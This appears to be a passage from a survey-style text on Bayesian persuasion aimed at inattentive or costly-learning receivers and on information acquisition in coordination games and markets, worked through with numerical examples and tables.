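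## Senders who design information for an inattentive receiver

A drug company planning a trial decides what to measure and how to publish the results before it knows what the trial will find, whereas a worker choosing a school already knows his own ability. Economists model the company's decision as a choice of signal structure, to which the sender commits before he knows the state. The receiver knows this structure when the message reaches her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, set out this model and gave the subject its name.

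The offer again brings the buyer a gain or loss of 10, with a prior of 0.4 that it is good, and the seller earns a fixed sum whenever she accepts. She accepts if her belief that the offer is good is at least 0.5. The seller can produce any set of beliefs that averages to 0.4, so he wants as much probability as possible on beliefs of 0.5 or more. If he puts probability $P$ on a belief of 0.5, the average belief can be 0.4 only if $0.5P \le 0.4$, so $P$ can be at most 0.8. He reaches this limit by approving every good offer and two-thirds of the bad ones. The buyer then accepts 80% of offers, although only 40% are good. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge who knows that 70% of defendants are innocent convicts 60% of them, because the prosecutor designed the investigation.

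The buyer knows the rule, and after an approval her belief is exactly 0.5, so accepting is as good as rejecting. The signal is therefore worth nothing to her. If reading it takes any effort, she won't read it, and the seller sells nothing.

### Giving her a reason to read

Suppose first that she must read all of the signal or none, at a cost of $c$. The seller now has to make the signal worth at least $c$ to her. If his approval raises her belief to $q$ and a refusal lowers it to 0, approvals come with probability $0.4/q$, and the signal is worth

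$$\frac{0.4}{q}(20q - 10) = 8 - \frac{4}{q}$$

The seller makes the signal's value to the buyer equal to $c$, which gives $q = 4/(8-c)$ and sales of $0.8 - c/10$. At a cost of 2, he approves a third of the bad offers, like the lenient assistant, and sells 60% of the time. At a cost of 4, he has to reveal the state, and he sells 40% of the time. A higher reading cost therefore makes him disclose more, until the cost exceeds 4 and even full disclosure won't get her to read. The buyer gains nothing from the extra disclosure, because the signal's value equals the cost of reading it whenever she reads.

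Dall'Ara extends this case to his partly attentive audience, where the sender cannot observe receivers' attention costs or their alternatives to accepting. He finds that if the alternatives cluster around one typical value, upper censorship is optimal for the sender. This rule reveals the exact state when it is below a threshold and sends a single message for every state above it, like a reviewer who gives exact scores to poor products and labels all the others "recommended".

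Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a buyer's alternative is worth 0.7. If reading is free, the seller can put the label on everything above 0.4, because labelled products then average 0.7. She buys 60% of the time. If reading costs her 0.025, the threshold has to rise to 0.5. Labelled products then average 0.75, so the label is worth $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ to her, which just covers the cost of reading.

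A seller has no particular reason to publish low scores when he faces a single known buyer, but he does when his audience is varied. Each score below the value of the typical alternative attracts a few buyers, and the number rises faster and faster as scores approach that value. Publishing these low scores separately, instead of averaging them, therefore gains him more buyers at the top of their range than it loses him at the bottom. Above the typical value the number rises more and more slowly, so he does better to merge the high scores into an average.

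When reading a seller's report takes a little effort, the potential buyers with the best alternatives stop reading first. Raising the threshold for the label makes the label more valuable and wins some of them back. Dall'Ara shows that, when the effort is small, the threshold is higher than it would be if reading took no effort. The seller also gains nothing by offering a menu of reports for different readers, since one well-chosen report leads to the same choices. A government that owns the news media and earns advertising revenue may value attention for its own sake. Such a government does best with two labels at the top instead of one, and the extra label makes the report worth reading for more people.

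### Readers who take in only part of it

A more flexible receiver can, with effort, learn any garbling of the information the seller provides. Dong Wei's *Persuasion Under Costly Learning* (2021) studies this case, and Jain and Whitmeyer's *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) restates his result for a single seller. The seller needs only two messages and can choose them so that the receiver processes both fully. The receiver is then strictly less informed than she would choose to be if the seller disclosed everything.

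The offer example shows how this works with the entropy cost. Let $b$ be her belief when she accepts and $a$ her belief when she rejects. The seller limits $b$ through the reliability of his approvals, but she decides how far below the prior she wants $a$ to go. Her payoff at any belief $x$, up to a constant, is the payoff from her best action plus $\lambda H(x)$. At her best choice of $a$, the straight line from $b$ just touches this curve, which means that

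$$\lambda\left(b \ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}\right) = 20b - 10$$

The right side is the buyer's payoff from accepting at belief $b$. The left side is the price of information times a measure of how far apart the two beliefs are. A lower $b$ lets the seller approve more bad offers, but it gives the buyer less reason to pay attention, so $a$ rises towards the prior and she rejects more often. At $\lambda = 10$, sales are highest when $b$ is about 0.60 and $a$ is about 0.30. The buyer then accepts 35% of offers, compared with 28% under full disclosure.

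The seller could get the same result by offering a sharper signal with beliefs of 0 and 0.60, because the receiver would ignore the part that made her certain the offer was bad. In this version, when attention requires more effort, the seller offers more information and the receiver takes in less of it.

### Readers who can do their own research

In Wei's model, the receiver must make an effort to read the sender's message and cannot learn more than it contains. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, reverse both assumptions. The message takes no effort to read, and the receiver can then make an effort to learn more, as a customer can after a test drive. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which she never does. The sender could have told her whatever she would go on to find out, and she would have ended up with the same beliefs and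 actions. So he can choose among signals that give her no reason to investigate further.

This argument requires the receiver's research to be as flexible as the sender's signal. If she can only buy one fixed test at a fixed fee, the sender may prefer to let her buy it.

In the offer example with $\lambda = 10$, the buyer investigates when her belief is between 0.27 and 0.73. The seller's approval therefore has to raise her belief to 0.73, and she accepts $0.4/0.73$, or 55%, of offers. The table compares this model with Wei's:

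| λ | Costly to read: belief after approval | Offers accepted | Buyer's payoff after costs | Free to read, costly to check: belief after approval | Offers accepted | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 80% | 0 | 1.00 | 40% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 70% | 0.44 | 1.00 | 40% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 51% | 0.46 | 0.88 | 45% | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 35% | 0.24 | 0.73 | 55% | 2.53 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.62 | 64% | 1.57 |

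When the message itself is costly to read, a higher cost hurts the seller and makes his approvals more reliable. The buyer does best at a moderate cost, because a seller who can count on her attention gives her nothing of value. When the message is free and only further research is costly, a higher cost helps the seller and makes his approvals less reliable, because she is less likely to check. At $\lambda = 10$ she gets 2.53 without doing any research, but would get only 0.40 from her own research if he said nothing. Dall'Ara describes the opposite effect in this two-state case, with more costly research leading to more disclosure, but Matysková and Montes prove that the buyer's payoff falls as research becomes more costly.

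Making research harder for the receiver can lead the sender to disclose more when the two disagree about how strongly to react. In an example from Matysková and Montes, the state is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the receiver chooses a whole number from $-2$ to $2$. She wants to match twice the state, and the sender wants her to match the state itself. If he told her the state, she would choose $-2$ or $2$. If she cannot do any research, he raises her belief in one of the states to 0.875, because above that she would switch from $1$ to $2$, or from $-1$ to $-2$.

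When she can do research at $\lambda = 15$, a belief of 0.875 would lead her to investigate, and she might then choose 2. He therefore moves her belief only as far as 0.84, and her average loss rises from 2 to about 2.25. She would be better off if she could not investigate. If $\lambda$ is low enough, he can no longer keep her from reaching extreme beliefs, and he tells her everything.

When processing information takes the receiver more effort, the sender can disclose more in both kinds of model. In Wei's and Dall'Ara's models, the sender discloses more to attract attention that the receiver would otherwise not pay. In the example of the extreme receiver, the sender can be more candid because doing so is less likely to prompt an investigation.

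### A well-meaning sender who still holds back

A sender who wants the receiver to decide well may still do best by withholding information. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies such a sender, who disregards the effort the receiver puts into processing information, as a teacher may want a student to do well in an exam however hard the student must study. The paper shows that full disclosure is best in every such problem if and only if there is one issue, meaning only two states. With two states, information can only help the receiver tell one from the other, but with three or more she also chooses which distinctions to learn, and the sender may want her to choose differently.

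The later paper by Lipnowski and colleagues gives an example in which a student answers exam questions, each of which has the answer true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). He can give any number between −1 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the right answer. Learning lowers his payoff by $\kappa$ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after. He finds it worthwhile to tell two messages apart if the square of the resulting change in his answer is at least $\kappa$ times the squared distance between the beliefs they lead to.

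Telling a true answer from a false one changes the receiver's answer by 2, while telling it from an uncertain one changes his answer by only 1. The squared distance between the beliefs is 2 in both cases. He learns the first distinction if $\kappa$ is at most 2, since $2^2 \ge 2\kappa$, but the second only if $\kappa$ is at most 1/2, since that requires $1^2 \ge 2\kappa$.

Suppose the three answers are equally common. With full disclosure and $\kappa$ between 1/2 and 2, the student learns only which side a question is on, and uncertain questions fall on either side at random. The teacher can do better:

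| κ | Average loss with full disclosure | Teacher's best policy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | Disclose everything | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | Present 14% of true and false answers as uncertain | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | Present every uncertain answer as false | 0.17 |
| 1.8 | 0.22 | Present 79% of uncertain answers as false and the rest as true | 0.21 |
| Above 2 | 0.67 | No policy helps | 0.67 |

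In the second row, the teacher makes the label "uncertain" less exact. The belief it produces moves closer to the other two, which makes the label easier to learn. The student now attends to a distinction he would otherwise ignore, and his loss falls by more than half, even though he knows the teacher's labels are sometimes wrong.

Lipnowski and colleagues call this policy downplaying. As $\kappa$ rises and attention becomes harder for the student, the teacher has to mislabel more questions. Once $\kappa$ reaches 6/7, he does better by exaggerating instead, presenting uncertain answers as definite. The student's mistakes are then more frequent but smaller.

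### Why a bare recommendation may fail

In these models, learning about the state reduces the receiver's payoff. *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) assumes that learning which message the sender sent reduces her payoff in proportion to mutual information. In the standard theory of persuasion, the sender loses nothing by replacing his signal with a plain recommendation to accept or reject. In this model he can do worse with a plain recommendation, because the receiver will sometimes ignore it.

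Suppose an adviser wants his boss to decide well. Six kinds of offer are equally likely: those worth 5, 20 or 40 to her, and those that would cost her 5, 20 or 40. At $\lambda = 10$, if a message means that the offer is worth $x$ or $-x$ on average, the choice rule of Matějka and McKay implies that she makes the wrong decision with probability $1/(1+e^{x/10})$. Her mistakes then cost her $x/(1+e^{x/10})$ on average. The adviser can choose among several levels of detail:

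| What the adviser sends | Mistakes when 5 is at stake | When 20 is at stake | When 40 is at stake | Average loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 38% | 12% | 2% | 1.66 |
| The exact value for 5, a joint message for 20 and 40 | 38% | 5% | 5% | 1.58 |
| Only "accept" or "reject" | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.23 |

The bare recommendation does worst because the boss doesn't know when the stakes are high, so she gives every message the same moderate attention. Reporting exact values works better, but she is careless with offers worth 20. If the adviser uses the same message for offers worth 20 and 40, the boss treats both as important. She then makes far fewer mistakes on offers worth 20 and slightly more on those worth 40.

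When both sides want the same thing, Bloedel and Segal find that the sender generally reveals low-stakes states exactly and pools medium and high stakes. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal 2019) adds two cases in which he should disclose everything. He should do so when there are only two states, as in *Attention Management*, and when the receiver's capacity is fixed. With fixed capacity, she will use all of it anyway, so withholding information can only narrow her options and make her choice worse.

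A sender who only wants the receiver to accept can use detail to get more bad offers accepted, which an honest adviser has no reason to do. Suppose that half of the bad offers would lose her 5 and half would lose her 40. If the sender merges them, she sees an average loss of 22.5 and accepts about 10% of them by mistake. If he describes each exactly, she accepts 38% of the first kind and 2% of the second, or 20% on average. These figures hold her general readiness to accept constant, although in the full model it also depends on what he discloses. Bloedel and Segal call this distracting the receiver, and in their model, too, the sender tends to disclose more information when attention takes more effort.

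### Competing for a reader

Jain and Whitmeyer mainly study two firms that compete for the same receiver, such as a doctor choosing between two drugs. They cite an estimate that skimming a month's research relevant to general practice would take 600 hours. Each drug is good with probability $\mu$. Each firm decides how much its published research can reveal, and the doctor can study either drug or both. Reaching the belief that a drug is good with probability $x$ lowers her payoff by $k(x-\mu)^2$.

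When $\mu = 0.4$, $k = 1$ and both firms disclose everything, the doctor does best to study one drug until her belief about it is either 0.15 or 0.65, which are equally likely. At 0.65 she prescribes it, and at 0.15 she prescribes the other drug without reading about it. If the first firm withheld some information, she could study the second drug instead and choose correctly just as often. The first firm therefore gains nothing by withholding information, and full disclosure is an equilibrium. A single seller, by contrast, would always restrict what she learns.

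The argument works only if attention takes enough effort that the doctor studies one drug and not both. Full disclosure by both firms is an equilibrium when $k$ is above 1/2 and $\mu$ lies between $1/(4k)$ and $1 - 1/(4k)$, a range that widens as $k$ rises. If attention takes no effort, one firm can gain by never giving conclusive proof that its drug is bad. A doctor who would have dismissed the drug then looks at the rival's research too, and sometimes finds that the rival's drug is worse. The later version of the paper, *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (2022), keeps this contrast.

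The inattentive doctor is no better off than an attentive one, even when firms disclose more to her. In the example, the drug she prescribes is good 52.5% of the time, and her payoff after the cost of attention is 0.46. A doctor with free attention gets 0.53 in an equilibrium where the firms disclose less. There is always an equilibrium in which neither firm discloses anything, because the doctor doesn't look and so wouldn't notice if one of them did disclose.

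Competition can also help when customers don't examine prices closely. A firm that expects little scrutiny is tempted to raise its price, and customers who expect this buy less often. *Competing to Commit* (2024) compares two competing firms with two that collude and finds that competition lowers prices and leads the customer to trade more often. When attention takes enough effort, the increase in trade outweighs the drop in prices.

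### Making the report harder to read

So far the seller has chosen the content of the report and taken the cost of attention as given. He may also be able to choose the cost, through the length, layout or wording. Suppose the law makes him disclose everything about the offer, and he decides how hard the document is to process before he knows whether the offer is good. The choice rule gives the share of buyers who accept:

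| λ | Buyers whose prior is 0.4 | Buyers whose prior is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% |
| 20 | 9% | 91% |
| 25 | 0% | 100% |

A seller whose customers are doubtful wants to write the clearest document he can, since they will reject anything they cannot follow. If his customers already lean towards accepting, he wants a document that nobody can follow, though he could simply say nothing if the law did not require disclosure. Deliberate obscurity is therefore most likely where disclosure is compulsory and customers already lean towards accepting. Persson reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which an expert hides a compulsory disclosure among irrelevant details.

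If the seller chose the format after learning the quality, customers would expect good sellers to write clearly and would treat an unreadable document as a sign of low quality.

Whether wording matters depends on how the cost of attention is modeled. If the cost is based on mutual information, only the probabilities of the messages matter, so changing the font has no effect. UCLA Economics reports that with other costs, the sender in Bloedel and Segal's model can benefit from simplifying or complicating the presentation while conveying the same information.

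### Whether the sender can commit

Nearly all these results assume that the sender is bound by his rule and that the receiver knows the rule before she decides how much attention to pay. Both parts matter. When reading costs 2, the seller promises to approve only one bad offer in three, and he sells 60% of the time. If he could break the promise without the buyer knowing, he would approve every offer, and a buyer who trusted him would accept them all. She foresees this and rejects without reading, so he sells nothing. She is no worse off than if he were bound by his promise, because the signal he promised was worth only what it cost her to read.

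When persuasion takes time, the receiver needs a reason to keep paying attention at every step. Suppose a seller releases his report one page at a time, and the buyer has to read a page to find out how informative it is. He has no reason to put anything useful to her on the last page, so she won't read it. That makes the page before it effectively the last, and by the same reasoning she won't read that page or any earlier one. If the pitch has no fixed end, she can reward an informative page by reading on and punish an empty one by leaving. Yeon-Koo Che and colleagues (2023) model such a pitch. They find that persuasion can fail completely, but that when listening and explaining take little effort, the outcome can be anything from nearly the seller's ideal to nearly full disclosure.

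Commitment is more plausible in some settings than others. A company that registers a trial in advance has partly committed itself, and the law forbids drug companies to falsify facts when they market to doctors. Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, study a case between full commitment and none. Everyone sees how the sender designs his test, but only he sees the result, and he can misreport it at a cost. If altering a failed test costs him more than a sale brings in, for example, he reports honestly, as if he had committed himself. They give conditions under which he reveals everything he has seen, and his inability to commit then amounts to an extra cost of producing the beliefs he wants.

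Commitment matters even to a sender who wants the receiver to choose well. Bloedel and Segal's adviser wants his boss to attend more closely than she would choose to, because he doesn't bear the effort. If he knows that an offer is worth 5, he is tempted to say it is worth 40, since she will then almost certainly make the right choice. She learns to discount such claims, so without commitment he can convey at most whether the offer is good or bad. In the example, he can then give only the bare recommendation, and her average loss from mistakes rises from 1.58 to 2.23.

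## Several people learning about the same facts

Two shopkeepers who study next year's demand before setting their prices each care what the other has found out, because neither wants to charge much more or less than her rival. This is true even though nobody designs demand to influence them. Economists call this kind of game a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of buying shares to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

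### Being right and matching a rival

Let $\theta$ be the price that demand will justify, measured as a difference from the usual price, with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a shopkeeper charges $a_i$ and her rival charges $a_j$, she loses

$$(1-r)(a_i-\theta)^2 + r(a_i-a_j)^2$$

The weight $r$ measures how much she cares about matching him. Setting the derivative to zero gives her best price:

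$$a_i = (1-r)E_i[\theta] + rE_i[a_j]$$

Each has a private signal $x$, which equals $\theta$ plus an independent error. Her best estimate of $\theta$ is $\delta x_i$, where $\delta$ is the weight her signal gets in the posterior. Her best estimate of his signal is also $\delta x_i$, because she knows nothing about his error. If he charges $w$ times his signal, she expects him to charge $w\delta x_i$, so her best price is $(1-r)\delta x_i + rw\delta x_i$. In equilibrium they use the same weight, so $w = (1-r)\delta + rw\delta$, which gives

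$$w = \frac{(1-r)\delta}{1-r\delta}$$

When $\delta = 0.5$, she gives her signal a weight of 0.5 if she doesn't care about matching his price, 0.33 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $r = 0.9$. Her signal is equally informative in each case, but she relies on it less as $r$ rises because it is a poor guide to his price, while both of them know the prior. If they both saw the same signal, each would give it a weight of 0.5 whatever the value of $r$.

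### Wanting to know what others know

To find what her signal is worth, split her loss into two parts:

$$(a_i - T)^2 + r(1-r)(\theta-a_j)^2, \qquad T = (1-r)\theta + ra_j$$

She has no influence over the second part, so learning helps her only by improving her guess at the target $T$. If he gives his signal a weight of $w$, the value of hers is

$$V = (1-r+rw)^2\,\delta$$

At $r = 0$ and $\delta = 0.5$, processing her signal is worth 0.5 to her whatever he does. At $r = 0.5$, it is worth 0.125 if he has not processed his signal and always charges the usual price, and 0.222 if he has processed it and gives it a weight of 1/3. If processing costs 0.17, she should process her signal only if he processes his, and the same is true for him. There is therefore one equilibrium in which both process and another in which neither does. Both do better in the second. Each processes mainly to keep up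 with the other, and when both process, each one's loss falls by only 0.111, which is less than the cost of processing.

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2009), in *Knowing What Others Know*, showed that in large groups, too, people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, and people who want to act differently prefer to learn different things. For many shopkeepers facing the same choice, the table gives the value of looking up $\theta$ exactly. A negative $r$ means that a shopkeeper's target moves in the opposite direction from the average action, as it might for a producer who wants to sell more when others sell less.

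| Share of others who have looked | Wants to match (r = 0.5) | Doesn't care (r = 0) | Wants to differ (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 1 | 1.78 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

If looking costs between 0.25 and 1, people who want to match each other have two stable equilibria, one in which everyone looks and one in which nobody does. At a cost of 0.5, there is also an unstable equilibrium in which 59% look. People who want to differ from each other have only one equilibrium at any cost.

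Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012), in *Information Choice Technologies*, show that whether there are multiple equilibria depends on how people learn as well as on their wish to match each other. Suppose each shopkeeper does her own research and can choose any precision (one divided by the variance of her error) at a cost of 0.1 per unit. At $r = 0.5$ the only equilibrium precision is 1.16, compared with 2.16 for someone who doesn't care about matching. She still wants to learn more when others do, but her precision rises by less than theirs, so there is only one equilibrium.

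Suppose instead that they all read the same newspaper from the beginning and decide where to stop, and that each word adds a little precision at the same cost. A word that the others have read helps a reader predict both demand and the others' prices. A word beyond the point where the others stopped helps only with demand, and at $r = 0.5$ it is worth only a quarter as much. The gain from reading on therefore drops suddenly there. Any common stopping point that gives a precision between 0.58 and 2.16 is an equilibrium. The group would do best at a precision of 1.24, but nobody gains by moving there alone.

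In an early presentation of their paper, Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006) applied this to a model by Ricardo Reis in which firms pay to learn the money supply and plan their prices until they next look. Suppose the firms take turns looking, do not discount the future, and pay twice the variance of a one-period change in the money supply each time. Firms that ignore each other's prices look every two periods. At $r = 0.5$, there is one equilibrium in which firms look every two periods and another in which they look every three. Prices respond more slowly to the same news in the second equilibrium, even though each look costs the same.

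### Accurate sources and clear sources

The newspaper reader takes in each word perfectly or not at all. Myatt and Wallace (2012), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games*, let people read a source more or less carefully, and distinguish its accuracy from its clarity. A reader's impression of a source is

$$x_i = \theta + \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

The author's error, $\eta$, is the same for every reader, and a source is accurate if this error is usually small. Each reader's own error, $\varepsilon_i$, comes from misunderstanding the source. Its precision is $tz$, where $t$ is the clarity of the source and $z$ is the attention she gives it.

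Each reader again forms a blurred impression of a signal, but here the signal is shared. Paying more attention removes only the reader's own error, and with unlimited attention she would take in the whole signal, including the forecaster's mistakes. People who read a forecast carelessly misread it in different ways, but the more carefully they read, the more their remaining errors are the forecaster's, which they share. Attention therefore makes a source more useful for predicting what other careful readers believe.

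Suppose the shopkeepers can read a long official forecast, with an accuracy of 4 and a clarity of 1, and a short summary in the trade press, with an accuracy of 1 and a clarity of 4. (Accuracy here is the precision of the author's error.) Attention costs 0.04 per unit. In equilibrium they divide it like this:

| Weight on matching, r | Attention to the official forecast | Attention to the summary |
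|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who doesn't care about matching gives the official forecast 81% of her attention. At $r = 0.7$, nobody reads the forecast, even though it is four times as accurate as the summary. At $r = 0.9$, everyone ignores both the forecast and the summary and charges the usual price.

The sources that go unread are always the least clear, however accurate they are. When a reader has barely looked at a source, almost all the error in her impression comes from her own reading of it, and clarity alone determines how fast attention reduces that error. The first unit of attention is worth about $t(1-r)^2/D^2$, where $D$ measures how much information she has from the prior and her other reading, and is the same for every source. She ignores a source if this value is less than the cost of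 attention. Accuracy affects only how much attention she gives to the sources she reads.

Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018) suggest in *Clarity Trumps Content* that this is why short-term investors may follow a television host's brief stock tips and neglect detailed financial statements. An investor who plans to sell soon needs to know what others will pay, and more of them will understand the tip in the same way than the statements. Processing costs alone might also explain the neglect, so they tested the theory in a laboratory.

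Myatt and Wallace's game has only one equilibrium in which actions are proportional to impressions, the kind they study. Banerjee and colleagues find several equilibria for some parameter values when readers must either process a source fully or ignore it. According to *Attention, Coordination, and Bounded Recall* (Pavan 2014, published 2025), an entropy-based cost can also produce several equilibria if people care enough about matching each other's actions, because further precision costs less for someone who already has a lot.

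Pavan also asks whether people attend to the right sources. If they care more about matching one another than is good for the group, they give too much attention to clear sources and too little to opaque but accurate ones. He then considers a reader who remembers her conclusion but not which source led her to it. She can no longer give the summary extra weight when she guesses what others will do, or discount an impression that is probably hers alone. She therefore shifts her attention towards sources of middling clarity relative to their accuracy, which are reasonable guides both to the facts and to what others will do.

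### When other people's learning makes yours worth less

Share traders face the opposite incentive. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, consider a share whose return is $u = \theta + e$. A trader can pay $c$ to learn $\theta$, but nobody can learn $e$. Traders who learn good news buy, which raises the price, so a trader who sees only the price learns some of what they know. She can't learn all of it, because random changes in the number of shares on offer also move the price, and she can't tell the two causes apart.

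If there is no interest and traders have a constant risk aversion $a$, knowing $\theta$ is worth

$$\frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\text{Var}(u \mid \theta)}$$

in money. The more traders learn $\theta$, the more the price reveals, and the closer this gets to zero. With $a = 1$, a variance of 1 for both $\theta$ and $e$, and a variance of 0.1 for the supply of shares, learning is worth 0.35 to the first trader who does it. It is worth 0.13 when half the traders have learned and 0.04 when all of them have. At a cost of 0.1, 59% of traders learn $\theta$, and the rest do equally well by reading the price.

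Without random variation in supply, the market has no equilibrium. If any traders learn $\theta$, everyone else can infer it exactly from the price, and those who paid have wasted their money. If no traders learn it, the price reveals nothing and learning is worth 0.35, so somebody will pay 0.1 for it. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices cannot reflect all available information when information is costly, because nobody would have a reason to gather it. They proved their results for normally distributed returns and constant risk aversion, and could not find a general proof.

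Less noise does not make the price more informative. When the variance of supply falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of traders who learn $\theta$ falls from 59% to 19%, and uninformed traders can infer exactly as much from the price as before. A heavier fine in the seller game similarly reduced reading without changing quality. A lower cost of learning does make the price more informative.

Hellwig and Veldkamp argue that learning a fact would become less valuable as others learned it, even if the price revealed nothing. Investors don't want to buy what everyone else is buying, and this alone makes each of them prefer information that others lack.

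### Learning before a joint gamble

In some coordination problems, people choose only whether to join. In *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, Szkup and Trevino study investors who can each pay $T$, between 0 and 1, to invest in a project. The project returns 1 to each person who invests if the share of investors who do so is at least $1 - \theta$, and nothing otherwise. If everyone knew that $\theta$ was, say, 0.5, there would be one equilibrium in which all invest and another in which none do.

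In a global game, each investor instead sees $\theta$ with a small error of her own, which usually leaves a single equilibrium. She invests if her signal is high enough, and the project succeeds if $\theta$ is above some threshold $\theta^*$. When investors have no prior information, the threshold follows from a short argument:

1. An investor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so she believes the project will succeed with probability $T$.
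2. Errors are symmetric, so the probability she gives to a state above $\theta^*$ equals the share of investors who would get lower signals than hers if the state were exactly $\theta^*$. Those investors stay out.
3. At $\theta^*$, therefore, a share $T$ stays out and $1 - T$ invests. The project just succeeds there, so $1 - T = 1 - \theta^*$ and $\theta^* = T$.

If $T = 0.6$, the project fails whenever $\theta$ is below 0.6, although it would succeed at any $\theta$ above 0 if everyone joined. This threshold does not depend on how precise the signals are.

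Liao and Szkup (2026), in *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, prove that the threshold stays the same when investors can pay for more signals after seeing a free one. An investor buys another signal only if the evidence so far leaves her close to indifferent. The cost, precision and number of available signals do not affect how often coordination fails, but better information helps more investors choose correctly when the state is away from the threshold.

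Liao and Szkup find that coordination would fail less often if investors who already mean to join stopped learning and those who mean to stay out got another signal, since it could only lead them to join. If investors followed this rule, failures would disappear as the number of available signals grew. But a policymaker could enforce it only by seeing each investor's private information.

These results require a completely flat prior, though Liao and Szkup find that they are a good approximation when the prior is vague. With a more informative prior, the precision of signals matters. Suppose $T = 0.5$, and investors start out optimistic, with a prior mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If the errors in their signals also have a variance of 1, the project succeeds whenever $\theta$ is above 0.22. If they all learn more and the error variance falls to 1/4, the threshold rises to 0.38, because they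 rely less on the shared optimism that had helped them coordinate.

In Szkup and Trevino's model, investors choose the precision of their signals in advance. Precision helps an investor avoid the mistakes of joining a project that fails and staying out of one that succeeds. If everyone's private information is precise enough relative to the prior, there is only one equilibrium. But an investor who wants to act as others do no longer necessarily wants to learn more when they learn more. Their learning moves the threshold, and if it moves to where she was unlikely to make a mistake anyway, her own information becomes less valuable.

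### Choosing what to look for

In a global game, investors choose how precise their signals are but not which states the signals distinguish. *Coordination with flexible information acquisition* (Yang, 2015) lets them design any signal at an entropy cost. When this cost is low, there are several equilibria again, including efficient ones. If the others join whenever $\theta$ is above 0.2, an investor wants to know only whether $\theta$ is above 0.2, and she can learn this almost exactly. If the others join above 0.7, she learns whether $\theta$ is above 0.7 instead. Investors can coordinate on many different thresholds because each learns about the threshold the others use.

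The entropy cost makes this possible because under it, telling 0.199 from 0.201 is no harder than telling 0 from 1. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* shows that if choices that jump at a particular state are infinitely costly, there is again a single equilibrium as the cost of learning shrinks. Each investor then acts as if every share of others joining were equally likely, and so as if the project would succeed with probability $\theta$. She joins if $\theta$ exceeds $T$, as in the global game. Dean and Neligh found that people judge the balls more accurately when the count is further from 50, which supports this assumption about jumps over the entropy cost.

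Yang's investors can learn about the state but not about each other. Denti (2016) points out that the outcome of a currency attack depends crucially on what people know about others' knowledge. Similarly, a depositor may care less about her bank's loans than about whether other depositors have read an alarming article. In his thesis, *Essays on information acquisition*, Denti lets players learn about one another's information as well, and finds that they have a strong incentive to do so in coordination games. He argues that this can explain how bank runs and currency crises begin.

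### Predictions that do not depend on the cost

The number of equilibria thus depends on details of learning that researchers can rarely observe. Denti and Ravid ask what one can predict without knowing these details. They assume only that a player who learns nothing bears no cost, that more information costs strictly more, and that players can choose any information.

Suppose a mediator knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player. A pattern of behaviour can arise under some cost of information if and only if it meets two conditions. The first, obedience, is that no player gains by disobeying a recommendation. The second, separation, is that if two recommendations give a player different beliefs, no action is best under both. Separation also applies to a person deciding alone.

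In their example, Ann and Bob can each invest in project A, project B or the market. One of the projects is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If they choose the same project, each gets 2 if it is the better one and 1 if it is not. Otherwise both get 0. Every plan in which they always make the same choice is obedient. One such plan has them sometimes both choose the market and sometimes both choose A, but it violates separation. When Ann expects Bob to choose the market, she gets 0 whatever she does, so she loses nothing by choosing A. She would therefore choose A every time and not pay to learn whether the plan called for A or the market. The only possible plans are those in which both always choose the market or neither ever does.

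Separation rarely matters this much. If the market pays slightly less than 0, nobody invests in it and the problem disappears. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, every obedient pattern is arbitrarily close to one that also satisfies separation. So in most games, an observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell whether players paid for their information or simply had it.

A researcher who does not know the cost of information can only bound a player's net payoff. The upper bound is what the player earns before that cost, and the lower bound is what she could earn by ignoring all recommendations and always taking the same action. In the version where the market pays slightly less than 0, the worst case is that Ann and Bob always choose the inferior project together. Each then earns 1 before costs but could earn 0.5 by always choosing A, so the cost of learning may be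 as much as half of what they earn. If their information were free, each would earn at least 0.6.

The best policy can depend on whether people are given information or have to acquire it. Denti and Ravid consider a planner who wants to protect investors in a distressed financial institution against the worst case. She may want to strengthen the institution's finances if the investors' information is given, but never if they have to acquire it, because then doing so has no effect on the worst case.

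## Evidence from games and from company disclosures

An investor who decides how closely to read a report has to guess how closely other investors will read it. Their choices depend on how hard the report is for them to read and on how closely they expect her to read it. Equilibrium models assume that she guesses correctly. Laboratory games can test this assumption, because the experimenter controls how hard the reading is and can ask each player how closely she expects the others to read. Company filings offer evidence with real money at stake, but researchers usually see only the filings and the share prices, so they have to infer who read what.

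### Guessing what an opponent can see

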